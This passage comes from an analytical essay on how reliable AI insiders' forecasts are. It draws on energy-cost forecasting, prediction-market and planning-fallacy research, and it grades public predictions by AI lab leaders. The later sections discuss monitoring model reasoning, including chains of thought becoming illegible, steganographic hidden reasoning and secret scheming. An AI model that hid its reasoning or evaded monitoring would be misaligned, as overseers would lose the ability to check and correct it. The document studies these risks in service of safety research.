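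Their account is about intuition, which a forecaster working from data and a formula needn't rely on. But a remark to a reporter about when models' reasoning will stop being readable is probably closer to intuition than to calculation, so it is fair to judge the remark by the two conditions.

### Energy costs, where trend lines did better than experts

Where cues are weak, simple formulas often predict better than professionals, mainly because the formulas use the cues consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formula was more accurate in 63 and the humans in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Those studies were about people, and the best comparison for technology comes from forecasts of energy costs.

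In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. One kind came from experts, who gave probabilities in formal surveys, and the other from formulas that extend past costs, using only data from before the forecast date.

The formulas rest on two old ideas. One is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The other is Wright's law, from 1936, in which cost depends on how much of the product the world has made:

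C = a × Q^(−b)

Under Wright's law, the cost of a unit is C = aQ^(−b), where Q is cumulative production and a and b are constants estimated from past data. Each doubling of Q reduces the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the "learning rate". If b is 0.32, the learning rate is about 20%. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws for predicting cost on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts.

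The formulas' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, one of the research centres involved. The formulas' 90% ranges were also much more likely than the experts' to contain the true cost. Both methods' median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor the experts had captured.

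The researchers warn against concluding that formulas generally forecast better than experts. Their comparison covered only six technologies and at most ten years, and the technologies are related, so one surprise in energy policy could have affected several at once.

Experts also underestimated how quickly the cost of wind power would fall. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 leading specialists on the cost of electricity from new wind farms. Their median forecast was a fall of 24% to 30% between 2014 and 2030, depending on the type of turbine, and they saw only a 10% chance of a fall of more than 40%. By 2019, onshore costs had already fallen by 28% to 36% and offshore costs by 28% to 49%. *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) found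 that costs had fallen faster than even the experts' low-cost scenario.

A trend line would have failed too. Onshore wind's long-run learning rate was 10% to 20%, but between 2014 and 2019 it was 35% to 46%. Those figures imply that global onshore capacity grew by roughly 70%, so at the historical rate costs would have fallen by only about 8% to 15%. Offshore wind costs had been rising until 2014, so a trend line would probably have predicted further increases. The experts at least foresaw that this trend would reverse.

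Several changes happened faster than the experts had assumed. Governments replaced fixed payments with auctions, which forced developers to compete on price, and turbines grew quickly. The experts had expected the typical North American onshore turbine to grow from 1.9 megawatts in 2014 to 3.25 in 2030. The US average reached 2.5 by 2019, which is 44% of the expected growth in 31% of the time. Cheap finance and materials also helped. The survey had told the experts to ignore these, so it would be unfair to blame them for that part, but it explains only a small share of the gap.

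The kind of organisation an expert worked for had no statistically detectable relationship with accuracy, so people at turbine manufacturers did not clearly beat academics or consultants. The manufacturers had been more cautious than other respondents about near-term progress, especially offshore. The more accurate forecasters of onshore costs tended to know the whole system rather than one component, and to know several regions. For offshore costs, a small group whom the organisers had identified in advance as leading experts did better. The more accurate forecasts also tended to have a wider gap between the median and low-cost scenarios. People at a manufacturer surely knew things about its next turbine that a consultant didn't, but the industry's costs also depended on auctions and on other manufacturers' turbines.

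The experts later lowered their cost forecasts but expected costs to keep falling at roughly the same pace. In a 2020 survey, 140 specialists expected costs in 2050 to be about half what the 2015 group had expected. They still forecast similar percentage reductions from the lower starting point, and for onshore wind these implied a learning rate of about 13%, back within the earlier range. They may be right, since the exceptional pace of the previous five years may not continue. But the pattern resembles that of the AI researchers who kept forecasting that a task was "about six years" away in Grace's successive surveys.

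Experts sometimes expect too much progress rather than too little. In the 2022 tournament, they overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so it is hard to correct an energy expert's forecast without knowing the technology.

### Methods, time horizons and the question of when

Studies of large collections of old forecasts cover more kinds of technology, but their scoring is much rougher. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods, and if they had shorter horizons. The forecast dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

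In the same study, asking experts produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, but quantitative methods got the dates right more often. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. The conclusion about experts deserves some caution, because almost any sensible invention arrives eventually and experts could get a high success rate by naming safe ones.

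*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) extended the work to forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects from population to spaceflight. Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers on the earlier study, took 761 usable forecasts from documents published between the 1960s and 2000. She counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be three years out in either direction. By that rule, a forecast of "about a year" would succeed if the event came roughly eight and a half to fifteen and a half months later.

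Trend analysis again beat expert opinion, and early and late errors were again about equally common. Every method did better than uninformed guessing. Beyond ten years, the length of the horizon no longer detectably affected accuracy. But Mullins could establish what had happened for only 57% of the usable forecasts. If the vaguer forecasts were harder to check, the results best describe the clearer ones. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that studies of this type, including Fye's, all had many limitations.

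Computing has been relatively easy to forecast. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) assessed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half were good, timely forecasts, but in computers and communication about 80% were. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but couldn't explain why from their data. One plausible reason is that chips improved steadily for a long time. If so, the advantage should extend to AI benchmarks, which also have trends, but not to a property such as the legibility of a model's reasoning.

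### Forecasting one's own field and one's own project

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked cancer researchers to forecast the results of the first six studies in a large project that repeated published cancer experiments, and reported the forecasts in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* The researchers estimated the chance that each repetition would again find a statistically significant effect, and the chance that the effect would be as large as in the original.

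On average, they gave a 75% chance of success on significance and 50% on size. Five of the six studies had reported results when the paper came out, and none had succeeded on either measure. A forecaster who said 75% for all five would have a Brier score of 0.56, more than twice the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. If each study had an independent 75% chance of success, all five would fail about one time in a thousand.

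More highly cited researchers were more accurate, but those with more expertise in the specific topic were less accurate. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters put too much trust in the original findings and underestimated how hard it is to repeat someone else's methods. Specialists may be especially prone to the first mistake because they have built their own work on those findings. Still, five studies with the same outcome are weak evidence about who forecasts well, for the same reason that the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament are.

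Forecasts of one's own work have a more predictable bias. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take them, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports the classic experiments.

In one of them, 37 psychology students estimated when they would finish their final-year theses.

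| Estimate or outcome | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| If everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% finished by their own predicted date, and the average student took a week longer than the average worst case.

In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. Participants talked mostly about how they would do the task and rarely about how long similar tasks had taken them before. When the researchers made people connect their past experience to the current task, the optimistic bias disappeared. Observers predicting when someone else would finish did not show this bias either; if anything, they expected too much delay. Observers don't have a detailed plan in mind, so they have less to distract them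 from how long past tasks took.

An insider who predicts when her company will finish something is in the same position as the students. She knows the plan, but the plan includes few of the things that will go wrong. "We'll ship a model that reasons in its activations next year" predicts a completion date, and the experiments suggest moving that date later. "Our activation monitor will be ready before we need it" is the same kind of forecast, but an error there would be more dangerous because a safety team might give up one method of oversight before the next one worked.

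Other forecasts about readable reasoning predict changes that nobody has scheduled, such as training gradually making a model's text less informative. The planning fallacy gives no reason to move the dates in these forecasts earlier or later.

It also matters whether the forecast is about one company or all of them. Students finished later than they predicted, but wind costs fell sooner than the industry predicted. Both can happen because a thesis depends on one particular person, while an industry advances when anyone in it succeeds. Suppose five labs each have a 20% chance of releasing a model with unreadable reasoning within a year. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one lab does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Labs share techniques and watch each other, so the chances aren't independent and the true figure would be lower. Even so, an engineer can predict too early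 a date for her own team and too late a date for the field.

### Compared with a forecast of a model property

None of these forecasters had quite the task of an insider who predicts what a model will be like in a year.

| Forecast | Wait for the answer | Earlier cases to learn from | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | A day | Hundreds a year | Small |
| Cost of wind power | Years | A few in a career | Too little progress |
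| Repeat of a cancer experiment | Often no answer, since few get repeated | Few | Too many successes |
| Finishing one's own thesis | Weeks | Many similar tasks, mostly ignored | Too early |
| Whether a model's reasoning will be readable in a year | A year | Very few | Unknown |

On some questions, an insider gets feedback as quickly as a weather forecaster does. Someone who runs training experiments may predict a test score on Monday and see it on Thursday, many times a year. Her forecast of how the next version will do on that test deserves trust. But there are hardly any completed cases, and no agreed measure, for forecasting whether people will be able to rely on the reasoning of next year's model. Kahneman and Klein's financial analyst is in the same position, and the insider's confidence in this second forecast may well come from her experience predicting test scores.

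Monitorability has almost no trend to extend, so the advice to prefer a trend line is hard to apply. Expert judgement may therefore be the best evidence available, even though it was the weaker method for energy forecasts.

Wind experts, energy experts in general and Carlini's readers all gave ranges that were too narrow. Of the findings here, this is the most likely to apply to AI insiders, because it held in fields with very different incentives. An insider's "about a year" should therefore be read as a wide range of dates. The direction of error is less consistent across fields. Energy experts were mostly too cautious and cancer researchers too hopeful, while the large collections of forecasts show no consistent bias in either direction. There is good reason to move the middle of the range only when insiders forecast their own projects, and then it should move later.

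Fye's contrast between predicting *if* something will happen and predicting *when* probably applies here too, with the same caution about safe predictions. Pachocki's statement that monitoring models' thoughts will keep getting harder is a claim about direction, so it deserves more weight than another insider's guess at the year monitoring will fail.

Energy researchers have also found it better to ask experts about a technology's characteristics than to ask them for the final number. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes work in which Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much they had to be customised for each site. The researchers then used past data on similar technologies to turn those ratings into learning rates. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the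 resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Those costs were already known, which made the test easier than a real forecast, but the same division of labour makes sense for AI. An engineer can say with some authority whether a prototype loops its layers or passes activations from one step to the next, even if her guess about when people will no longer be able to follow its reasoning is no better than anyone else's.

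## What inside access adds and what distorts insiders' statements

Insiders sometimes have data that answers a question outsiders can only forecast. This is the reason to defer to them, and records from betting markets inside companies partly support it. But those markets also show that employees are too optimistic about their own projects, and public predictions by people at AI labs have been hard to grade even when they included a date.

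### Results that outsiders hadn't seen

The clearest example from a frontier lab is RLSlow, the mid-2023 project that convinced Pachocki that training reasoning models would scale. He recalls spending the night of the first results at the office with a colleague, trying to absorb that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" and wondering how to alert people. Outsiders could only guess whether this kind of training would work until OpenAI released o1-preview more than a year later.

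Insiders' lead can be much shorter, as it was with o3's FrontierMath scores. Any such lead lasts only until the company publishes the result, and it helps only with questions that the result bears on. An insider's forecast therefore deserves the most deference when it is probably based on an unpublished measurement.

Pachocki told this story three years later, when everyone knew that reasoning models had worked. Researchers at OpenAI have presumably also been excited by results that led nowhere, but people rarely write essays about those. Without a count of them, nobody can say how often such confidence is justified. Pachocki also describes large training runs as experiments and adds that "we are sometimes surprised by their results", so having seen the last run doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the next.

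### Employee prediction markets

Some companies have used prediction markets to record their employees' forecasts before the outcome was known, which avoids hindsight bias. In these markets, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share pays $1, a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) analysed markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials company they call Firm X, which an earlier version (2013) names as Koch Industries.

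| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | Hand-picked staff |
| Number of traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Number of markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Quarterly company goals | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | Economic figures, commodity prices, politics |
| Market's squared error as a share of the expert's | 73% | 74% | 91–92% |

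The markets beat the experts at all three companies. Ford provided the strongest test because its expert was a professional, and most of the traders couldn't see the expert's official sales forecasts. The market's squared error was about a quarter lower than the expert's, but with only 78 forecasts, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). At Google and Koch, the "expert forecast" was inferred from how someone had set up the market. A Gmail product manager, for example, would divide the possible numbers of new users into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The people who set up these markets may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecaster.

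These results are a reason to listen to a wide range of employees, since they evidently knew things the designated expert didn't. But the experts were insiders too, so the comparison can't show whether employees forecast better than outsiders. The gain was smallest at Koch, where nearly all the questions were about the outside world and employees had less private knowledge. This fits the idea that inside access improves forecasts, though the three companies differed in many other ways.

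Employees trading in Google's internal prediction market were too optimistic about the company. They overpaid by about 10 percentage points for shares in outcomes that were good for Google, and by about 24 points for shares in projects finishing on schedule. They showed no reliable bias about demand for Google's products and were somewhat too pessimistic about outside news. The bias was worst for the outcomes employees had most control over, which fits the planning fallacy that Buehler and colleagues found in thesis students.

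At Google, people who worked on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They leaned optimistic and did not profit from their closeness to the project. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic, made money, and helped push prices back towards the right level. New hires, most of them straight from university, were also more optimistic than their colleagues. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that newcomers mistook these goals for forecasts.

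If AI labs are similar, the best person to ask about a project may be an experienced engineer on a different team, because the project's leader knows more about it but is more likely to be too optimistic. The optimism bias among Google's traders had essentially disappeared by the end of the two and a half years, as traders gained experience and less skilled ones dropped out. An employee who occasionally talks to reporters gets no comparable training.

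### Analysts with classified information

A well-known claim suggests that secret information helps forecasters very little. In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that top forecasters from outside government "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts", although the analysts could read intercepted messages. The forecasters competed in a US government tournament as members of the Good Judgment Project, the research team that coined the term "superforecaster". People have since cited the claim as proof that superforecasters beat insiders.

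Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). The main study, by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, compared the project's forecasts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014 with those from a prediction market run inside the US intelligence agencies. The project's best method was much more accurate, by 34.7% according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that now sells superforecasters' predictions. But they also say that fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius published his figure, and that they don't know what it was based on.

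The winning method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so the study doesn't show that superforecasters beat analysts. Leech and Yagudin had interpreted it that way but corrected this after a reader objected. The method also gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%, while the analysts' market had neither adjustment. When both groups used a prediction market, they were about equally accurate. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market.

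So the 30% gap mostly reflects a better way of combining forecasts. The equal result for the two markets is more informative, because it suggests that classified access gave the analysts no visible advantage. But this is uncertain because, as one commenter on the review pointed out, analysts could choose their questions. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble.

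A lab insider's private information is also more useful than an intelligence analyst's. The insider may have already measured the property that outsiders are trying to predict, while intercepted messages give the analyst only partial evidence of what a foreign government may do. Leech and Yagudin thought that expertise might help more in machine learning than in geopolitics, though with only 40% confidence.

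### The public record of four predictions

Todd's comparison of groups found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic about AI, but individual predictions show how much this verdict depends on who grades them.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline and test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" | Three to six months; whose code left open | Missed, according to most graders |
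| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | First AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025; no measure | Disputed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025 | Goal of "an automated AI research intern" | September 2026; no public test | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, August 2021 | A year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 | Events given by year; no probabilities | Technology mostly right, politics mostly wrong |

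Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his prediction on 10 March 2025, saying "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all the code. The "may" makes this second prediction almost impossible to prove wrong, although many people later quoted it as a firm one.

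If "the code" means all the world's code, the first prediction was badly wrong. After six months, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it and got an F, with an estimate that AI had generated 20% to 25% of the code in actual use. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also lists it as missed. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published seven months after the prediction, Ryan Greenblatt used a more lenient reading that counted only Anthropic's code, and still thought the prediction had failed. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared codebases, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Counting useful throwaway scripts would have brought the share closer to 90%.

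Amodei judged his own prediction more generously. In September 2025 he said that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. Greenblatt blames Amodei for this more than he blames the journalists, and he advises against putting much trust in Amodei's unprepared remarks, even on simple factual questions.

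Critics judged Amodei's prediction about AI-written code less harshly as the technology came closer to fulfilling it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, hadn't written any code for more than two months. John Gruber had marked the prediction in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later, but in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) he decided that Amodei's main fault was being too facile. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction. The Decoder's headline on the same document put the share above 90%.

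Amodei was right about the direction but too early on the date, even for his own company. Greenblatt read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance within six months, which would give a Brier penalty of 0.42. He expected the real figure to be nine to fifteen months. That range looks about right, as does Todd's rule of thumb that what leaders expect in six months takes six to eighteen. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That accuracy is good for a forecast of a decade-long trend, but it is little help to a safety team that needs to know whether models' reasoning will stay readable for one more year or three.

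Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a January 2025 blog post called *Reflections* that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger counts this as missed too, although taken literally it required only a few agents at a few companies. Kwa (2026), a note by a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic data showing that by the last quarter of 2025 Anthropic's staff were merging 2.5 times as much code per person as in earlier years. In the wider economy, people were using AI for only 5.7% of work tasks. Altman and Amodei both work where AI tools arrive first, so they may easily assume that the rest of the economy is like their own companies.

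The research intern is the only one of the four predictions that came true on schedule, if OpenAI's own assessment is right. Altman announced it as an internal goal and warned that the company might "totally fail" to reach it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company had succeeded. A November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, reported that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models. Managers would disagree about whether that performance qualifies as an intern's, and OpenAI had published no test in advance, so outsiders have to rely on the company's judgment.

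Kokotajlo has the best record, but he earned it without inside access. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. Nardo checked it claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026). Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and then agents. Nardo also counts his estimate of about 5×10²⁵ calculations for the largest training run of 2024 as right. Kokotajlo wrongly predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and the splitting of the internet into separate ideological camps. Nardo credits forecasters like him with taking trend lines seriously when the results sounded like science fiction, but anyone could have drawn those lines in 2021. Readers also remember this scenario partly because it held up well, so the record may somewhat overstate his skill.

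After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with a team of forecasters. Nardo judges its technical forecasts to be roughly on track, but Kokotajlo's time inside a lab apparently didn't help with the political ones. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and others still compete.

### What distorts insiders' statements

Some of these errors are ordinary overconfidence. Others come from the insider's position, and they don't all push in the same direction.

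#### Money and recruitment

AI companies need investors, customers and recruits, all of whom like fast progress. Greenblatt at Redwood Research noted that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that AI was advancing quickly and that his own prediction had come true.

Money can also affect forecasts without any intent to mislead. When Google's share price rose by 2%, roughly a typical daily move, traders in its internal markets soon priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher. The effect faded within about a day. Cowgill and Zitzewitz think the most likely explanation is a company-wide change of mood. They also point out that people may choose an employer partly because they are optimistic about its future. If a lab hires people who already believe in rapid progress, many of their forecasts will be bullish but sincere.

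Insiders often have an incentive to play down safety problems. A company gains nothing commercially by announcing that it is losing its main way of checking its models, so Pachocki's warnings about monitoring are a little more credible.

#### Safety advocacy

Insiders who want others to prepare also have a reason to stress the earliest plausible date, because a late warning does more harm than an early one. Pachocki's essay warning about monitoring calls for slowdowns and international coordination, and The Decoder reported that Anthropic published its data on AI-written code while arguing for the option of a global pause. Stressing the earliest date is sensible in a warning, but a listener who hears "about a year" needs to know whether it is the speaker's best guess or the worst case worth planning for.

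Worry may have distorted Kokotajlo's forecast of a surge in AI propaganda. He later said the surge had happened, but "not to the extent that I was afraid it would". Worried forecasters don't always predict early dates, though. Greenblatt puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20%, yet he criticised Amodei for predicting too much too soon.

Commercial hype and safety advocacy can both lead insiders to forecast dates that are too early, so an enthusiast and a worrier who agree that something is a year away may be making the same error for different reasons.

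#### Secrecy

When insiders can't reveal their evidence, they are asking listeners to accept their conclusions on trust. Pachocki wrote that "based on internal results" he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue until AI improves itself, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how strong those results are.

Outsiders who get to see a lab's evidence may be less convinced by it than insiders are. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR thought the survey results were little help in judging the level of risk, because of the small sample and how Anthropic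 had framed the questions.

Secrecy also affects which forecasts become public. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted an internal prediction market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a famous debacle. Google kept some of its most important goals out of its markets because the prices could have amounted to inside information about its shares. Reporters filter forecasts further by quoting the most striking remarks.

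Listeners may also give a forecast too much weight because it is described as "based on internal results." A commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review described experiments in which people gave information more weight when they believed it was secret.

#### Colleagues' shared assumptions

People who work together tend to make similar forecasts. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found strong correlations between the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other. Neighbours may share good information or the same mistake, and either way a second neighbour's forecast adds less information than a forecast from someone in another building.

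A mistaken belief can spread through a company this way. At a conference called The Curve, an Anthropic employee repeated the claim that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, which Redwood Research considers "straightforwardly false". The employee may have heard the claim from Amodei, so repeating it may not be independent confirmation of his statement.

Employees can also misjudge their own work in the same way. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its newest model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. An experiment by METR in early 2025 gives good reason to doubt such estimates. Software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to the developers' inexperience with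 AI, a problem that Anthropic's staff don't have.

#### Control over the outcome

Insiders can help make their own forecasts come true. At the same event where he predicted AI-written code, Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach its third safety level, ASL-3, that year. The level is for models that could seriously help an unskilled person make weapons such as pathogens. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to a new model in May 2025, saying that this was a precaution and that it had not yet established whether the model needed them. The forecast was useful for anticipating what Anthropic would do, but its success is weaker evidence that Amodei could predict the models' abilities.

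A company's control over an outcome can also make insiders' forecasts fail. For six quarters in a row, Google set a goal of hiring a certain senior executive and missed it. Employees had been betting heavily against the hire. A manager joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", and explained that the company had changed its plans for the role. Google made the hire that quarter. A trader who had bet on a seventh failure would have lost, partly because managers had listened to the earlier bets.

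The same could happen with readable reasoning. If OpenAI's staff predict that monitoring will fail within a year and the company changes its training in response, that change may prevent the failure. A grader who looks only at the outcome would then mark the forecasters down for a useful prediction.

### How far AI is speeding up AI research

In 2026, insiders made many statements about how much AI is speeding up its own development. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model. The figures for Anthropic alone, all from that spring, range from less than two times to eight times.

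| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8× | Anthropic's records |
| Research staff's output, compared with having no AI | 4× | Median answer in Anthropic's poll |
| A researcher's total output | About 2.5× | Kwa's estimate |
| Overall pace of AI progress | "Well short of" 2× | Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model |

These figures can all be roughly right, because they measure different things. Kwa shows how to get from the first to the last. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output depends equally on code and on everything else they do:

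output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI tends to write longer code, and some of it is barely useful. Research also needs computing power, which AI coding tools don't supply. Greenblatt suggests that the pace of progress may depend on labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same computing power, 2.83 times the labour gives only 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, times the pace. Other people at METR disagree with parts of Kwa's analysis, but it shows how misleading it would be to quote the 8× figure as the speed-up in AI progress.

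By autumn the estimates had risen. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is easier here than trusting an employee's because METR saw the data and doesn't sell the models.

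METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company that only wanted to hype its progress would have overstated it. Anthropic may have been more conservative there because a large figure in a risk report can oblige it to take further precautions, whereas reporting a large increase in engineers' output makes it look successful. METR's finding doesn't prove this motive, and honest caution about a hard measurement could produce the same result.

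Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In effect, an insider forecast triggered a formal safety rule. The forecast deserves more weight than a remark to a reporter because companies can face legal liability for misleading investors. But Anthropic published no probability or date for it, so outsiders can't score it.

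Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October 2026, the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the unusually high score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *The News International*.

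Kavukcuoglu may have been using "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for any help that AI gives in building its successors. Such help could be valuable without changing the trend, if progress would otherwise have slowed. Or something may have changed at the lab in those few weeks. The interview alone would give nearly the opposite impression of the company from the October statement. The October statement is safer to rely on because it refers to a particular index and a share of code changes that Google could measure again.

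## Predictions of when models' reasoning would stop being readable

Since early 2025, lab insiders, outside researchers and users of forecasting sites have predicted when AI models' reasoning will stop being readable. Their predictions cover three different events. The text might turn into gibberish, models might start reasoning in their activations instead of in text, or the text might stay readable but reveal less about what a model is doing. Any of these could happen without the other two, so people who give different dates don't necessarily disagree.

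### Garbled text

An unnamed OpenAI researcher predicted the earliest date. In The Information's *Will Chains of Thought Stay Readable for Long?*, which probably appeared in June 2025, Rocket Drew reported that this "pessimistic" researcher expected the leading models' chains of thought to become illegible in about a year, which would be around June 2026.

The researcher may well have seen text that outsiders couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic showed users only a summary of their models' reasoning, and Google had just started doing the same. But Drew's sentence leaves unclear which models count as leading, how much of their text has to be illegible, who has to be unable to read it, and whether "about a year" was a best guess or a worst case. The word "pessimistic" suggests that Drew had heard more hopeful views.

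The reasoning behind the prediction is that companies mostly reward these models for correct answers, so a model sometimes learns a shortcut that includes some gibberish. Researchers had warned Drew that this was happening more often as companies trained larger reasoning models.

Saleem's *In About A Year, We Might Lose The Ability To Detect* left out the word "pessimistic" when reporting the prediction, and changed the predicted outcome from illegible text to losing the ability to tell whether models are secretly scheming. It did include a useful example of garbled reasoning. While working on a chemistry problem, DeepSeek's R1 model mixed real terminology with fragments such as "Practisingproduct transition vs adds this.to productmodule" and still reached the correct answer, 11. Some garbling therefore existed before the researcher made the prediction, which can only have been about how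 common it would become.

A forum user made nearly the opposite prediction, probably in spring 2025. The user gave a 70% chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Pro, all current or recent models then, would understand the topics in at least 99% of the chains of thought of all ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026. The prediction excluded models that someone had deliberately trained or prompted to be harder to understand.

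This prediction is much easier to score than the OpenAI researcher's remark, because it has a probability, a threshold and named readers. But understanding the topics is an easy test to pass. R1's chemistry passage might pass, since a reader can tell that it is about counting carbon atoms, so both predictions could come true. Outsiders would also need the raw text, which companies hide, to score the prediction. *There might be a canary for chain of thought illegibility*, a forum post that repeats the prediction, suggests a related test in which one model writes the reasoning and another uses it to write the answer. If a model had developed a private language, other models would probably no longer be able to use its reasoning.

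Safety researchers who wrote a set of forecast questions in 2025 divided unreadable text into three kinds.

- **Linguistic drift:** the model develops a language that people can't read, beyond ordinary abbreviations or switching between human languages. It still counts if people could translate it with a larger sample.
- **Steganography:** the text reads normally but hides reasoning about something else.
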